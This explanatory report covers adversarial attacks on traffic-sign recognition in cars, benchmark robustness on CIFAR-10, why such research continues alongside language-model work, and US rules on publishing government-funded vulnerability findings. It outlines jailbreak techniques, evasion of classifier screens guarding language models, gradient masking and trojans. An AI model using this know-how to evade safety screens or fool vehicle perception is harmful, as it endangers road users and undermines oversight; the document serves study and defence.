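For a = 0.1 this is about 0.88. The hiding attack seems nine times as effective as the appearing attack when success is counted by frame, but the appearing attack succeeds about seven times as often when it is counted by approach. The attacker would need a success rate of about 96.6% per frame to hide the sign on half of all approaches, but only 3.4% to make a false sign appear on half of them.

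Eykholt and colleagues had expected a car to take a majority vote over several frames. An attack with a 90% chance of working in each of 20 independent frames would then succeed more than 99.99% of the time. If the car remembers a sign after recognising it once, the same stickers must fool the same network in all 20 frames, which happens 12% of the time.

Real frames are not independent. Two frames a fraction of a second apart show almost the same picture, and glare or rain can affect a whole approach. If an attack works in one frame, it will therefore probably work in the next. The extreme case is that all 20 frames give the same result, which leaves the attacker with only one trial. In between, the frames might form four groups of five, with the same result throughout each group:

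| Relationship between the 20 frames | Real sign hidden throughout (90% per frame) | False sign detected at least once (10% per frame) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12% | 88% |
| Four independent groups of five identical results | 66% | 34% |
| All results identical | 90% | 10% |

Similarity between frames thus helps the hiding attack and hurts the appearing attack. With enough of it, the advantage of the false sign disappears.

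Distance complicates this further, because the sign looks larger and clearer as the car gets closer. If a hiding attack always works in the first 18 frames of an approach and always fails in the last two, its average success rate is 90%, but it never hides the sign for the whole approach. The same pattern can help an appearing attack. In a daylight test by Ma and colleagues, one detector detected their false stop sign in 17% of frames at 25 to 30 metres and in every frame within 5 metres. The average over all distances was 64%, but a car that stores detected signs would have stored this one by the end of the approach.

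The example also depends on the assumption that one frame is enough. If the software stored a sign only after detecting it in at least three of the 20 frames, it would store the same false sign on about 32% of approaches instead of 88%, and the hiding attack would succeed on about 68%. An attacker who doesn't know a particular car's rule can't calculate the odds of success against that car.

Wang and colleagues re-examined earlier attacks using their own measures of success, which account for memory. They concluded that hiding a sign from a system with memory is in theory at least as hard as making one appear, and that the success rates can differ by 93.8 percentage points or more. Measures that ignore memory could be wrong by about 50 points. In UC Irvine's announcement, lead author Ningfei Wang said memory made it "much easier than we expected" to fake a stop sign.

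### False signs on two more cars

Ma and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the UC Irvine study, studied the appearing attack. They used an image generator to design posters that look like graffiti or a logo but are detected as road signs. An attacker could put such a poster on a billboard or the back of a van without touching a real sign.

Researchers tested 60-centimetre posters on cars from two leading brands. One poster stood in for a 5 km/h speed limit sign and another for a "children crossing" sign. On a sunny afternoon, each car drove past ten times in each scenario, with the poster either straight ahead or off to the side. Someone in the back seat watched the displays. After each pass, the team moved the car away until its memory had cleared, so that one detection would not be counted several times. The false sign appeared on the display in 97% of passes.

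This is consistent with the low success rates in the earlier study. The posters came from a newer method designed to work across different models, and the team tried them only as appearing attacks, which memory helps. The sample was also small, with two cars and ten passes per scenario. The team did not report testing a false stop sign on either car, and one car could not recognise stop signs.

A car that displays a sign doesn't necessarily brake for it. To study braking, Ma and colleagues tested their false stop sign in a driving simulator, where it made the car stop in all ten trials. Three rival designs never made it stop, which the team attributed to the distance at which the car recognised them. The simulated car recognised the SIB pattern, for example, only when it was already close, so even a detection stored in memory would come too late to affect its driving.

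The posters were less convincing as ordinary street scenery. Of 121 people who looked at images from the study, 21% took the team's design for a real sign, but only 41% thought it was likely to appear in daily life. A panda-covered poster by the road might attract attention, although a driver would have much less time to look at it than the survey respondents did.

Many researchers still test sign recognition without cars. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), published a month after the study of false signs, tested altered signs on A4 paper against four recognition models. One model has the same name, Gtsrb-CNN, as a classifier that Eykholt and colleagues built eight years earlier. Such experiments are cheap and easy to repeat, and they can help researchers understand why a network fails. However, they don't test the car's memory or how the car uses the reading.

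### What the cars revealed, and who could publish it

Examining a model file would not reveal the memory, whether a car responds to stop signs, or whether its cruise control uses the speed limit, because these all belong to the software that handles the model's outputs. McAfee's researchers learned about the link to cruise control from owners' forums and Tesla's release notes, then confirmed it by driving.

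A failed attack on a finished car is hard to interpret. If a sticker has no effect, the network may have recognised the sign correctly, or the car may have corrected the network's error with a map or an earlier reading. A different pattern might still succeed on the same car. Other sensors can also limit the harm from a misread sign. The Drive's *Research shows how self driving AI can be hijacked* notes that a self-driving car that misses a covered stop sign will still detect cross traffic and brake. This is less reassuring for an ordinary car whose software only reads signs and leaves the rest to the driver.

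Outsiders could do this work because the cars were on sale. McAfee borrowed Teslas from its employees, and neither McAfee nor the university teams had to ask a manufacturer for access to a model. Government funding did not prevent publication. The US National Science Foundation and Department of Transportation helped fund the UC Irvine study, which is in the foundation's public repository.

The researchers withheld some details that would identify the cars. Wang and colleagues listed five car models although they had tested only four, so that readers could not be sure which ones they had tested. Ma and colleagues hid the brand marks in their photographs. As a result, owners can't look up whether their car is vulnerable, and no manufacturer has to answer for a named product the way Mobileye did in 2020. Another team could still check the findings by buying or renting several popular models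 and printing the patterns. Outsiders can't do this with the military ground vehicles that DARPA wants to test.

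## Why these systems are studied alongside language models

Research on attacking machine-learning models once dealt mainly with small classifiers. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) says the field has since shifted to large language models. Researchers have three main reasons to keep working on conventional systems as well: organisations still use many of them, the simplest version of the evasion problem remains unsolved, and experiments on small classifiers give results that others can check. The evidence for these reasons is uneven, and critics have serious objections.

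### How many conventional systems are in use

Public counts of AI systems exist for a few sectors, and each count uses a different unit. US federal agencies report their uses of AI to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which combines the reports into one inventory. The 2025 inventory, which OMB published in April 2026, has 3,611 entries, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Agencies had deployed or piloted only 1,818 of these.

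Global Government Forum puts the growth since 2024 at 105%, whereas Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69%. They agree on the new total but use different totals for 2024. Global Government Forum starts from 1,757, while Brookings seems to start from about 2,130, judging by its percentages. Brookings also warns that agencies report inconsistently and that some of the growth is probably due to clearer instructions from OMB.

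According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, 11 agencies reported 1,110 uses of AI in 2024, of which 282 were generative and 828 (75%) were not. In 2023, 539 of 571 uses (94%) were not generative. The share of non-generative uses fell, but their number rose by more than half.

This sample probably overstates the generative share, because GAO chose agencies that had reported generative uses. It also left out the Department of Defense, which is exempt from some of the reporting rules. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report off-the-shelf commercial AI in consolidated form, so a mail filter or malware scanner like the ones described earlier may have no entry of its own. An office chatbot may not have one either, so it is unclear whether the inventory undercounts conventional or generative systems more.

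Conventional systems dominate much more clearly in medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a list of AI-enabled devices that companies may sell in the United States. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) counted 1,614 entries up to June 2026, of which 1,230 (76%) were in radiology. The listed devices do things like flag findings on a scan, reduce noise in an image or detect an irregular heartbeat. The FDA authorised a record 335 in 2025 and another 181 in the first half of 2026.

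The list records permission to sell a device, so it doesn't show whether any hospital uses it. A new version of a product can also get its own entry. When Alshahrani merged such entries, 1,195 devices remained. The list may also omit some devices, because the FDA finds them mainly by searching their public summaries for AI-related terms. The agency's page, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, says the list is not comprehensive. About a quarter of the entries are scanners and other imaging equipment with AI built in, and the people who operate them may not know it is there.

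The FDA has said it will explore ways to label devices that contain language models. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Singh, Bapna and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,016 authorisations and found over 100 devices that use AI to generate data, but none that used a language model. Sources disagree on whether this is still true. In June, UpDoc (2026), a company that sells software for managing chronic disease, announced FDA clearance for what it called the first device with language models that deal directly with patients. But Mesko, in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, writes that no authorised device used generative AI or a language model as of September 2026. In August the FDA (2026) was still asking for views on how to regulate generative devices. Even if UpDoc is right, language models are rare among authorised devices.

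Generative systems now outnumber other AI systems in British finance. The sector's regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published a survey in October 2026. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that generative AI made up 56% of the AI systems in use at responding firms. In the previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), only 17% of use cases relied on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative products.

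The two percentages are not directly comparable. One is a share of systems and the other a share of use cases, and "generative" and "foundation model" don't mean quite the same thing. The samples also differ, since 118 firms answered the earlier survey and 196 answered the 2026 one. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that most of the detailed findings rest on 105 full responses and describe the participants, not the whole sector. Ten firms accounted for 43% of the systems reported. Still, differences in wording and sampling probably don't explain the whole jump from 17% to 56%.

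A count of systems also weights them all equally, so a fraud detector that scores every card payment counts the same as a chatbot with a dozen users.

The argument from deployment is therefore strong for medical devices and reasonable for civilian federal agencies, at least as of 2024. It is weak for British finance if it depends on the number of systems. None of these counts includes privately owned cars or weapons, and we can't tell from them whether anyone has a motive to attack a system. A model that reduces noise in hospital scans could be very common without anyone ever trying to attack it.

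### A small problem that remains unsolved

Researchers have studied evasion most thoroughly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels, and 10,000 of the pictures form the test set. Each pixel has three brightness values, for red, green and blue, on a scale from 0 to 255, so a picture has 3,072 values in total. In the most common version of the test, the attacker may change each value by at most 8, about 3% of the scale. Researchers write this limit as 8/255. It corresponds to ε in the linear filter described earlier, except that the attacker can now change all 3,072 values at once.

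A model gets credit for an image only if it gives the right answer whatever the attacker does within the budget. If f is the model, x an image and δ the attacker's change, then

robust accuracy = share of images for which f(x + δ) is correct for every δ with all |δᵢ| ≤ 8/255

Nobody can check this by trying every δ. Each brightness value has up to 17 permitted settings, so a single picture can have up to 17^3072 versions, a number with almost 3,800 digits. Researchers usually run an attack instead and count the images on which it fails. The result is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might succeed on more images.

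Many early defences looked good only because their inventors had tested them with a weak attack. An attack that follows the gradient fails when the gradient is zero, and a developer can make it zero without making the model any safer. Suppose the developer of the linear filter rounds every feature to the nearest 0.1 before calculating the score. A tiny change to a feature then almost never affects the score, so the gradient is zero, the attack makes no progress, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the filter was secure.

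An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when choosing a direction. With ε = 0.05, moving every feature against the sign of its weight pushes about half of them across a rounding boundary. Each of those changes by 0.1, so the average change is still 0.05 per feature. With the 1,000 features and weights of 0.02 from the earlier example, the score falls by about 1.0, from 0.8 to about −0.2, as it would have without the rounding. The defence therefore stopped the test from working without protecting against this attacker. Researchers call an attack adaptive when it is designed around a particular defence.

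RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, tests them with a common set of strong attacks so that results are comparable. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images in this ranking rose from 44% to 71% in about six years. A model in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) then classified 73.7% of the 10,000 attacked images correctly. Ordinary networks classify well over 95% of the unaltered images correctly, but an attack can reduce an undefended network's accuracy to about 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes.

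People classify attacked images more accurately than the 2024 model, though not perfectly. Three members of the research team correctly classified about 64% of the 2,629 images that the model got wrong. If they had also classified the other 7,371 correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%, about 17 percentage points above the model's. This estimate is rough because it relies on three team members and an untested assumption. The team also concluded that 727 of the altered images were invalid, so a perfect score on the benchmark is not a sensible target. Without those images, the model's robust accuracy would be about 79%.

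Debenedetti and colleagues compared the two kinds of training and found that more computing power improves robust accuracy, but less than it improves ordinary accuracy. The 2024 study fitted curves to its results and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, close to the estimate for humans, even with ideal training images.

Most real attackers, including the phishers described earlier, would not stay within the 8/255 limit. Rando and colleagues therefore call the benchmark a "toy" problem whose solution is necessary but not sufficient for a secure image classifier. They argue that researchers who can't make progress on a narrow, formal problem have little hope of securing language models, which is a much vaguer problem.

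This is plausible but not certain. As the phishing detector showed, a product can stop an attack that its model misses, so a company may not need to solve the benchmark. A sceptic could also argue that if a decade of work still leaves a quarter of small photographs vulnerable, another decade may not be the best use of researchers' time.

### What a small classifier makes easier to measure

If a model labels an altered picture of a cat as a dog, the attack has clearly worked. Rando and colleagues argue that attacks on language models lack this clarity, and that researchers now find it harder to define the problem, solve it and evaluate proposed solutions.

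Jailbreaks are prompts that get a language model to produce content its developer wants it to refuse. A jailbreak succeeds if the answer is harmful, but "harmful" has no formal definition. Early experiments searched the answer for certain phrases. Researchers now commonly use another language model to judge the answer, but many of these judges count anything other than a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. Human judges who aren't experts also struggle, for example to tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

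A judge can also hide a defence's failures. Suppose that 30 of 100 attacks produce harmful answers and the judge detects 24 of them. If the developer adds a filter that makes the same mistakes as the judge, it blocks those 24 answers, and the measured success rate of the attacks falls from 24% to zero. The other six harmful answers still get through, because both the filter and the judge miss them. This can't happen on CIFAR-10, because every test image comes with a correct label.

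Jailbreaks also have no accepted equivalent of the 8/255 limit on changes to an image. That limit makes sense because a misclassified picture of a cat is only interesting if it still looks like a cat. The developer of a language model wants it to withhold dangerous answers whatever the prompt looks like, so an attacker may try anything. Researchers have used role play, social engineering, strings of gibberish and very long prompts. In some experiments they even retrain the model, which would trivially defeat an image classifier. But it isn't clear that every successful prompt should count as a jailbreak. Someone who asks a model to repeat a harmful text technically gets a harmful answer but learns nothing new.

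Finding the worst case is also harder for language models. An image attack can follow the gradient by adjusting brightness values gradually, and it finds worse inputs than people do. Text consists of separate units that can't be adjusted gradually, and Rando and colleagues describe the automated methods for attacking it as close to random search. Human experts still find better attacks than these methods do. A language model's reported resistance is an upper limit, like robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but researchers know much less about how far the true value falls below it.

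Other experiments become expensive or impossible to repeat on language models. To study a trojan in a small classifier, a researcher can train one copy on poisoned data and another on clean data, but a single training run for a leading language model can cost millions of dollars. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a second team may unknowingly test a different system. It also becomes unclear whether a text was in the training data, since a model might know much of the plot of a Harry Potter book from reviews and encyclopaedia articles even if its developer never included the book.

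Prompt injection is a partial exception. If an attacker tries to make a model send an unauthorised email, a researcher can check whether it sent one. But the range of possible attacks is unlimited, and a realistic test needs a working environment with email and other tools.

Rando and colleagues consider some opposing views. One is that the problems only look harder because researchers now work on real security instead of an artificial exercise. Another is that newer language models are harder to attack than older ones, so the field is making progress. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may resist typical attacks better, but say that resistance to the worst attacks has barely improved and that researchers can't measure it well enough to be sure.

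The paper's conclusion is more modest than its title. The paper concludes that informal attacks are still valuable when they reveal a clear and immediate danger, but that researchers seeking scientific understanding should choose precisely defined problems. It doesn't call for everyone to go back to image classifiers. A researcher could instead study jailbreaks that only add a prefix of fixed length. The argument does support keeping small classifiers for testing new defences, because failures there can show up quickly and clearly.

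### Objections

The most obvious objection is that language models now do more damage. Agents, which are language models that act through other software, caused serious security incidents in 2026, while the attacks described earlier on Cylance's scanner, Proofpoint's filter and the cars were researchers' demonstrations. Financial regulators are also worried about agents. Legal 500 reports that the FCA will extend its incident-reporting rules to significant AI failures and near misses, and that a senior FCA official called near-miss reporting for agents a regulatory priority. In the 2026 survey, 80% of firms expected the hacking abilities of the most advanced AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

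These are good reasons to work on language models urgently, but they don't make conventional systems safe. Firms also limit what agents may do. Of the financial firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed agents, but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. According to Lewis Silkin, most agents make recommendations, and firms are reluctant to let them execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. People and older software presumably still make many of the most consequential decisions.

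Some protections for language models are classifiers. Rando and colleagues list external classifiers and detectors among the common defences. These screen prompts or answers and try to block the harmful ones. An attacker who rewrites a request to get it past the screen is carrying out an evasion attack, much like a spammer. Evasion is an old problem, but some of these screens are large language models, so results from small networks may not apply to them directly.

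Use of narrow models is still growing in some places, which weakens another objection, that general models are replacing them and will soon make work on them obsolete. The British survey gives this objection some support, but narrow models' share can fall while their use grows. At the agencies that GAO examined, use of both kinds increased, and a chatbot that summarises documents doesn't do the work of a model that recognises faces. FDA authorisations are still increasing too, and language models have little to do with that. A small network can also be the practical choice when it has to check every email attachment or run inside a camera.

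General models might also be harder to fool. In the 2024 CIFAR-10 study, OpenAI's general model GPT-4 correctly classified 44% of the 2,629 images that had fooled the specialised model, without any training for the task. With the same assumption about the remaining images, its overall accuracy would be 85%, against 73.7% for the specialised model. But the comparison favours GPT-4, because the researchers calculated the changes to fool the specialised model. An attack aimed at GPT-4 might have reduced its accuracy much more. The human estimate has a similar weakness, though an attacker can't compute gradients for a person.

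Methods may not carry over between conventional systems and language models. Adversarial training works well on images partly because the attacker's options are limited and easy to search, which isn't true of text. The TrojAI programme found that trojan detectors transfer poorly even from one conventional domain to another.

Lessons about testing seem to transfer better to language models. Some researchers now try to detect jailbreaks from patterns in a language model's internal calculations. Rando and colleagues point out that similar detectors for altered images once looked promising but then failed against new attacks. They add that the versions for language models have already shown weaknesses. Methods can also transfer in the other direction, and researchers adapted a language-model attack for Magika.

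Practitioners have often found the academic work unrealistic. *Ares* (2022), which presents a simulation for testing attackers against defenders, describes a survey in which most organisations had heard of adversarial examples but lacked the tools to deal with them. One response was "This looks futuristic". The paper attributes this partly to researchers assuming attackers that practitioners have no reason to worry about.

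Grosse and colleagues studied this more systematically in *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022). They described specific attacks to people who work with AI, then asked how relevant each one was to their job and why. They sorted the answers into categories that included "Has not encountered threat", "Other threat more likely" and "Did not understand threat scenario". A low level of concern can thus reflect sensible priorities or a misunderstanding, so it is not a reliable measure of risk.

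*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse et al., 2023) compared the attackers described in academic papers with how companies actually use AI. Earlier studies had found low to medium concern among practitioners. The paper suggested that this level of concern might be justified, because companies give outsiders little access to their models and so little to attack.

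This is the strongest objection to much of the older research, and it fits Apruzzese and colleagues' finding that real attackers prefer simple tricks. It applies less to products that anyone can buy, such as Cylance's scanner or a car, and to products that leak their scores, as Proofpoint's filter did.

Researchers also have reasons for this work that don't depend on a realistic attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note that an attacker can make a model with better-than-human accuracy do no better than guessing, which suggests that it makes decisions very differently from people. They see robustness as a measure of progress separate from ordinary performance. Someone who studies the CIFAR-10 image dataset for this reason doesn't need to show that real attackers would alter such images, but shouldn't present the result as a security finding.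 Rando and colleagues similarly ask that each paper make its purpose clear.

### How to divide the effort

Rando and colleagues describe the shift towards language models but give no figures for papers or funding, so their account doesn't show how much work on conventional systems remains. Not all funders follow the trend. DARPA, for example, excluded language models from its SABER programme.

The number of systems in use is a poor guide to the value of one more study, which also depends on the likely harm and the chance that the study will change anything. Better figures would therefore not settle how to divide the effort. A test of a common medical device might reveal a serious fault even though thousands of people are already studying language models. Another small gain on CIFAR-10 might help nobody, and it may be expensive, because the best results often come from large models that industrial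 laboratories spend heavily to train.

The arguments above favour testing conventional systems that have a plausible attacker and that outsiders can reach. They also favour using small classifiers to find out whether a new defence or testing method works at all before anyone relies on it for a language model. The case is weaker for work on defences that slightly improve a benchmark score but that no product is likely to use.

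Military systems have the most obvious attackers, but researchers usually need access and money from a government to test them, and the government can then limit what they publish.

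## The rules that decide what a government-funded researcher may publish

Whether a researcher may publish a flaw depends largely on who paid for the test, whose system it was and what the researcher signed. Suppose a test finds that a camera system recognises 80 of 100 parked vehicles, but only 40 once each has a printed patch on its roof. The US government can either classify such a result, so that only cleared people may see it, or leave it unclassified and limit its release through contract terms, handling rules and export law.

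### What the government may classify

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) set the rules for classified information. The Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that supervises classification across the government, reported that the rules were still in effect in August 2025 (*Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States*, 2025). Reform was still under discussion in May 2026, when the Public Interest Declassification Board listed it among its plans (*Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025*, 2026), so the 2009 order seems to be in force in late 2026.

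An official may classify information only if four conditions hold:

1. The official has original classification authority, a written power to make the first decision that a fact is secret.
2. The government owns, produced or controls the information, or someone produced it for the government.
3. The information falls into one of eight categories.
4. The official reasonably expects disclosure to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

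A fact is Confidential if officials expect its release to cause "damage," Secret if they expect "serious damage," and Top Secret if they expect "exceptionally grave damage." Just Security's *Dispelling Myths*, whose authors worked at the CIA and the Defense Department, stresses that officials don't have to be certain of the damage and that they classify information, not documents. A 20-page paper may contain a single Secret sentence, and under the order, agencies must mark which portions are classified and, where practicable, move a small classified part into an addendum.

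Three of the eight categories can easily cover a flaw in an AI system: weapons systems, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems. If the patch hides vehicles from a military drone, the result could fit all three. If a university tests a shop-bought camera with its own money, the category doesn't matter, because the government didn't commission the result and doesn't control it. If the army ran the same test, it could classify its own figures.

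The order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or mistakes, to restrain competition, or to spare a person or organisation embarrassment. Officials therefore may not classify a detector's poor results just because the contractor wants them kept quiet. If there is significant doubt about whether to classify information, officials must leave it unclassified, and if the doubt is about the level, they must choose the lower one. But this rule creates no right that a court can enforce.

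Officials also may not classify "basic scientific research information not clearly related to the national security". A general proof of why patches fool neural networks would probably be protected, but the hit rate of a particular drone would not, because it isn't basic research and it relates to national security.

### Harmless facts that become secret together

An official may classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that none of them reveals alone and that itself meets the conditions for classification. Suppose that three public documents describe a drone. Its camera has 2,000 pixels across a field of view of 40 degrees, so each degree gets 50 pixels. Its detector needs a vehicle to be at least 25 pixels long, which is half a degree. A typical target is 7 metres long. The greatest distance at which the drone can recognise the target is then

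7 / tan(0.5°) ≈ 800 metres

An enemy would find that number more useful than any of the facts behind it, so the rule makes sense. But it is hard on authors, because a paper can be secret even if they have checked every sentence against a list of secrets and found no match.

### How long a secret lasts

When officials classify information, they must set a date or an event on which the secrecy ends. If they can't settle on an earlier date, the period is 10 years, or up to 25 if the information is sensitive enough. No information may remain classified indefinitely. For the patch, the drone's retirement might be a sensible event. Ending secrecy when a retrained detector arrives would be riskier, because the new version may share the old one's weakness, as the retraining experiment with Gmail's file-type model showed.

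Records of permanent historical value lose their classification automatically after 25 years, but an agency head may exempt some information, including information that would reveal current vulnerabilities of systems or impair the use of state-of-the-art technology in a US weapon. A flaw in a weapon still in service could therefore stay secret for longer. A leak doesn't declassify information, so a cleared researcher may have to stay silent about something newspapers have already published.

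### Classification guides

Most people who mark documents as secret have no original classification authority. They practise derivative classification, reusing information somebody else has already classified and carrying over its markings. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones in 2017, or about 840 derivative decisions for each original one. The ratio is rough, and there is no newer one because the oversight office stopped publishing government-wide counts when it judged the agencies' data too poor.

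To keep all these people consistent, an official with original authority approves a security classification guide, which lists the facts about a subject that are secret, with the level and duration for each. Guides may also list facts that are open. An invented guide for a drone's detector might contain these entries:

| Fact | Marking |
|---|---|
| The programme tests printed patches | Unclassified |
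| How to calculate a patch on a public detector | Unclassified |
| Which detector the drone uses | Unclassified, but controlled |
| How far a patch lowers the drone's hit rate | Secret until the drone retires |
| How high the drone flies on missions | Secret for 10 years |

Under this guide, an engineer who writes that the patch halved the drone's hit rate must mark the sentence Secret, even if the engineer thinks an enemy already knows. A sentence saying only that the team tested patches is unclassified. A vague guide causes problems, for example if it gives "vulnerabilities" a range from Unclassified to Secret and leaves the choice to the reader.

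Such defects are common in the few guides the Information Security Oversight Office has examined recently. In fiscal year 2024, it found fault with eight of the nine guides it reviewed from the Department of Commerce, the State Department and DARPA. Two did not give a level for each item of information. Three gave no specific reasons or left too much of the decision to the user. The office doesn't say which agency wrote which guide, and nine guides are too few to represent the whole government.

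The guide for SABER, DARPA's programme on battlefield AI, is itself controlled. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) offers it only to eligible organisations, so a researcher may not be able to read it before deciding whether to seek the work.

### Models trained on secret data

The 2009 order doesn't mention trained models, so officials must rely on its definitions. Derivative classification includes "generating in new form" information that is already classified. A company that trains a detector on Secret photographs calculates the model's weights from them. Attackers can sometimes recover training data from a finished model. A cautious engineer would therefore treat the weights as Secret, even if only 10 of the 100,000 training photographs were Secret. If the photographs have different declassification dates, the latest date applies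 to the model.

A detector that returns only boxes and labels may reveal almost nothing about any single photograph, but this may differ between models, which is a good reason for a guide to settle the question before training begins.

The same reasoning applies to an adversarial patch. A researcher with white-box access to a Secret detector calculates the patch from the detector's gradients, so the printed pattern contains some information about the secret weights. A patch calculated on a public detector, like the ones that Wang and colleagues tried on cars, contains no such information. If the researcher tests this patch on the Secret detector, the success rate could still be Secret, in which case the researcher could publish the pattern but not the fact that it works on that detector.

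### Fundamental research

In the early 1980s, US officials feared that the Soviet Union was collecting military technology from American universities and scientific conferences. A National Academy of Sciences panel led by the physicist Dale Corson reported in 1982 that open research accounted for very little of the loss. In September 1985 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which largely settled the dispute in favour of openness.

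NSDD-189 defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly. The definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production. The results of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires the government to control federally funded fundamental research at a college, university or laboratory, it must do so by classifying the research. An agency must consider whether to classify the work before making the award. If the work is unclassified, the agency may restrict how researchers conduct or report it only where a statute provides for that.

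The directive leaves little room for treating unclassified work as too sensitive to publish. It is broader than the 2009 order's protection for basic science because it includes applied research, but it doesn't prevent classification. The Bush administration reaffirmed the directive in 2001. In 2010 the Pentagon told its offices to treat basic research, and applied research done on university campuses, as fundamental, with rare exceptions.

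NSDD-189 has two weaknesses. It is a presidential directive, so a president can withdraw it without Congress. Its definition of fundamental research is also partly circular, because research qualifies if its results are ordinarily published. If a university accepts a clause that lets the sponsor block a paper, the project no longer fits the definition and loses the directive's protection. An agency that wants to control results without classifying them can therefore write such a clause into the contract, and the university has to decide whether to refuse the money.

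### Limits on unclassified work

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is material that officials have not classified but that agencies must or may still protect, because a law, a regulation or a policy for the whole government says so. The White House's *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2010), another executive order, created the category to replace each agency's own markings. By the end of the 2024 fiscal year, only about half of agencies had completed and implemented their CUI policies, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence did not expect to finish until the end of 2029.

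The Reporters Committee's *Pentagon seeks extraordinary new power to evade transparency* calls the meaning of controlled unclassified information (CUI) "nebulous and expansive". CUI has dozens of categories, including water assessments and data sets with space applications. The most relevant category for a test of military AI is controlled technical information, which is technical information with a military or space use.

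Marking a record as controlled unclassified information (CUI) does not by itself exempt it from the Freedom of Information Act, the law under which anyone may request government records. In June 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress to let the defence secretary withhold CUI that is also "national security information" if the secretary determines in writing that the harm from disclosure outweighs the public interest. If Congress agrees, outsiders could find it harder to obtain unpublished, unclassified test results.

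The Defense Department also puts a distribution statement on its technical documents, which tells holders who else may have a copy:

| Statement | Who may receive the document |
|---|---|
| A | Anyone |
| B | US government agencies |
| C | US government agencies and their contractors |
| D | The Defense Department and its US contractors |
| E | Defense Department offices |
| F | Only those whom the responsible office approves |

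The letters don't run strictly from open to closed, since C allows wider distribution than B. The department has to give a reason for using B, C, D or E. Accepted reasons include export control, test and evaluation, and information about vulnerabilities, so an office that wants to keep the patch result from the public will easily find one.

The most direct limit on contractors is a disclosure clause in the contract. The Defense Department's standard version, DFARS 252.204-7000, forbids a contractor to release any unclassified information about the contract without the contracting officer's written approval. It exempts information that is already public and projects that the contracting officer has determined in writing to be fundamental research under NSDD-189. The contractor must request approval at least 10 business days before the planned release, but the clause sets no deadline for the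 answer. The government began to rewrite its procurement rules in 2025, so the wording may have changed.

Such a request leads to pre-publication review, in which reviewers look for classified information, CUI and export-controlled data, and sometimes for conflicts with government policy. People who hold a security clearance also sign a nondisclosure agreement that can require review of what they write. This duty attaches to the person and can continue for decades after the contract ends.

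Export controls apply regardless of who funds the research. The State Department controls technical data about weapons, and the Commerce Department controls technology with both civilian and military uses. Showing either kind of information to a foreign student in a US laboratory can count as an export. Both sets of rules exclude published information and the results of fundamental research, but the exclusion for research can lapse if the university accepts restrictions on publication. A restriction that takes a project outside NSDD-189 may therefore also require the university to check the nationality of everyone in the laboratory.

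### The patch in four settings

If a university team buys the camera and pays for the test itself, the team decides what to publish, much as McAfee's researchers did with the Teslas. It may release the pattern, the code, the fall from 80 vehicles to 40, and the camera's name. It would customarily warn the manufacturer first, but the secrecy rules don't require this.

The government has one unusual power over private work, the secrecy order. If the team applies for a patent on the patch, the Patent Office can impose one at a defence agency's request, and the inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Otherwise the team has no government decision to appeal. The manufacturer might sue, for example over the camera's licence terms, and a court would then decide.

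If a defence agency pays for the same test through a fundamental-research grant, it considers whether to classify the project before it awards the money. If it leaves the project unclassified, the researchers decide what to publish and can release as much as the unfunded team could. The agency may ask for a copy of the paper, but if it claims a veto over publication, it can no longer treat the work as fundamental research.

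A grantee might unexpectedly discover that the patch also works on a detector in a US weapon. Grantees who believe that their results need classification must protect them and promptly send them to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify them. The four conditions still apply. Whether the government controls a grantee's result may depend on the terms of the grant.

If the agency classifies the result, the researcher's options for contesting the decision depend on whether they have a clearance. Only an "authorized holder", someone who meets the conditions for access, can formally challenge the classification. A researcher without a clearance can request a declassification review, as members of the public can, but would have to argue about information that the agency no longer has to show them.

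In the third setting, a company tests the patch on a prototype detector for the army, under a contract with the standard disclosure clause. The contracting officer, normally with advice from the programme's managers and security reviewers, decides whether to approve the paper for public release, refuse it, or ask for changes. One compromise would be to publish the method with results from a public detector and put the prototype's results in a report under Statement D. Readers of the paper would then learn that patches can work, but not that this prototype is vulnerable.

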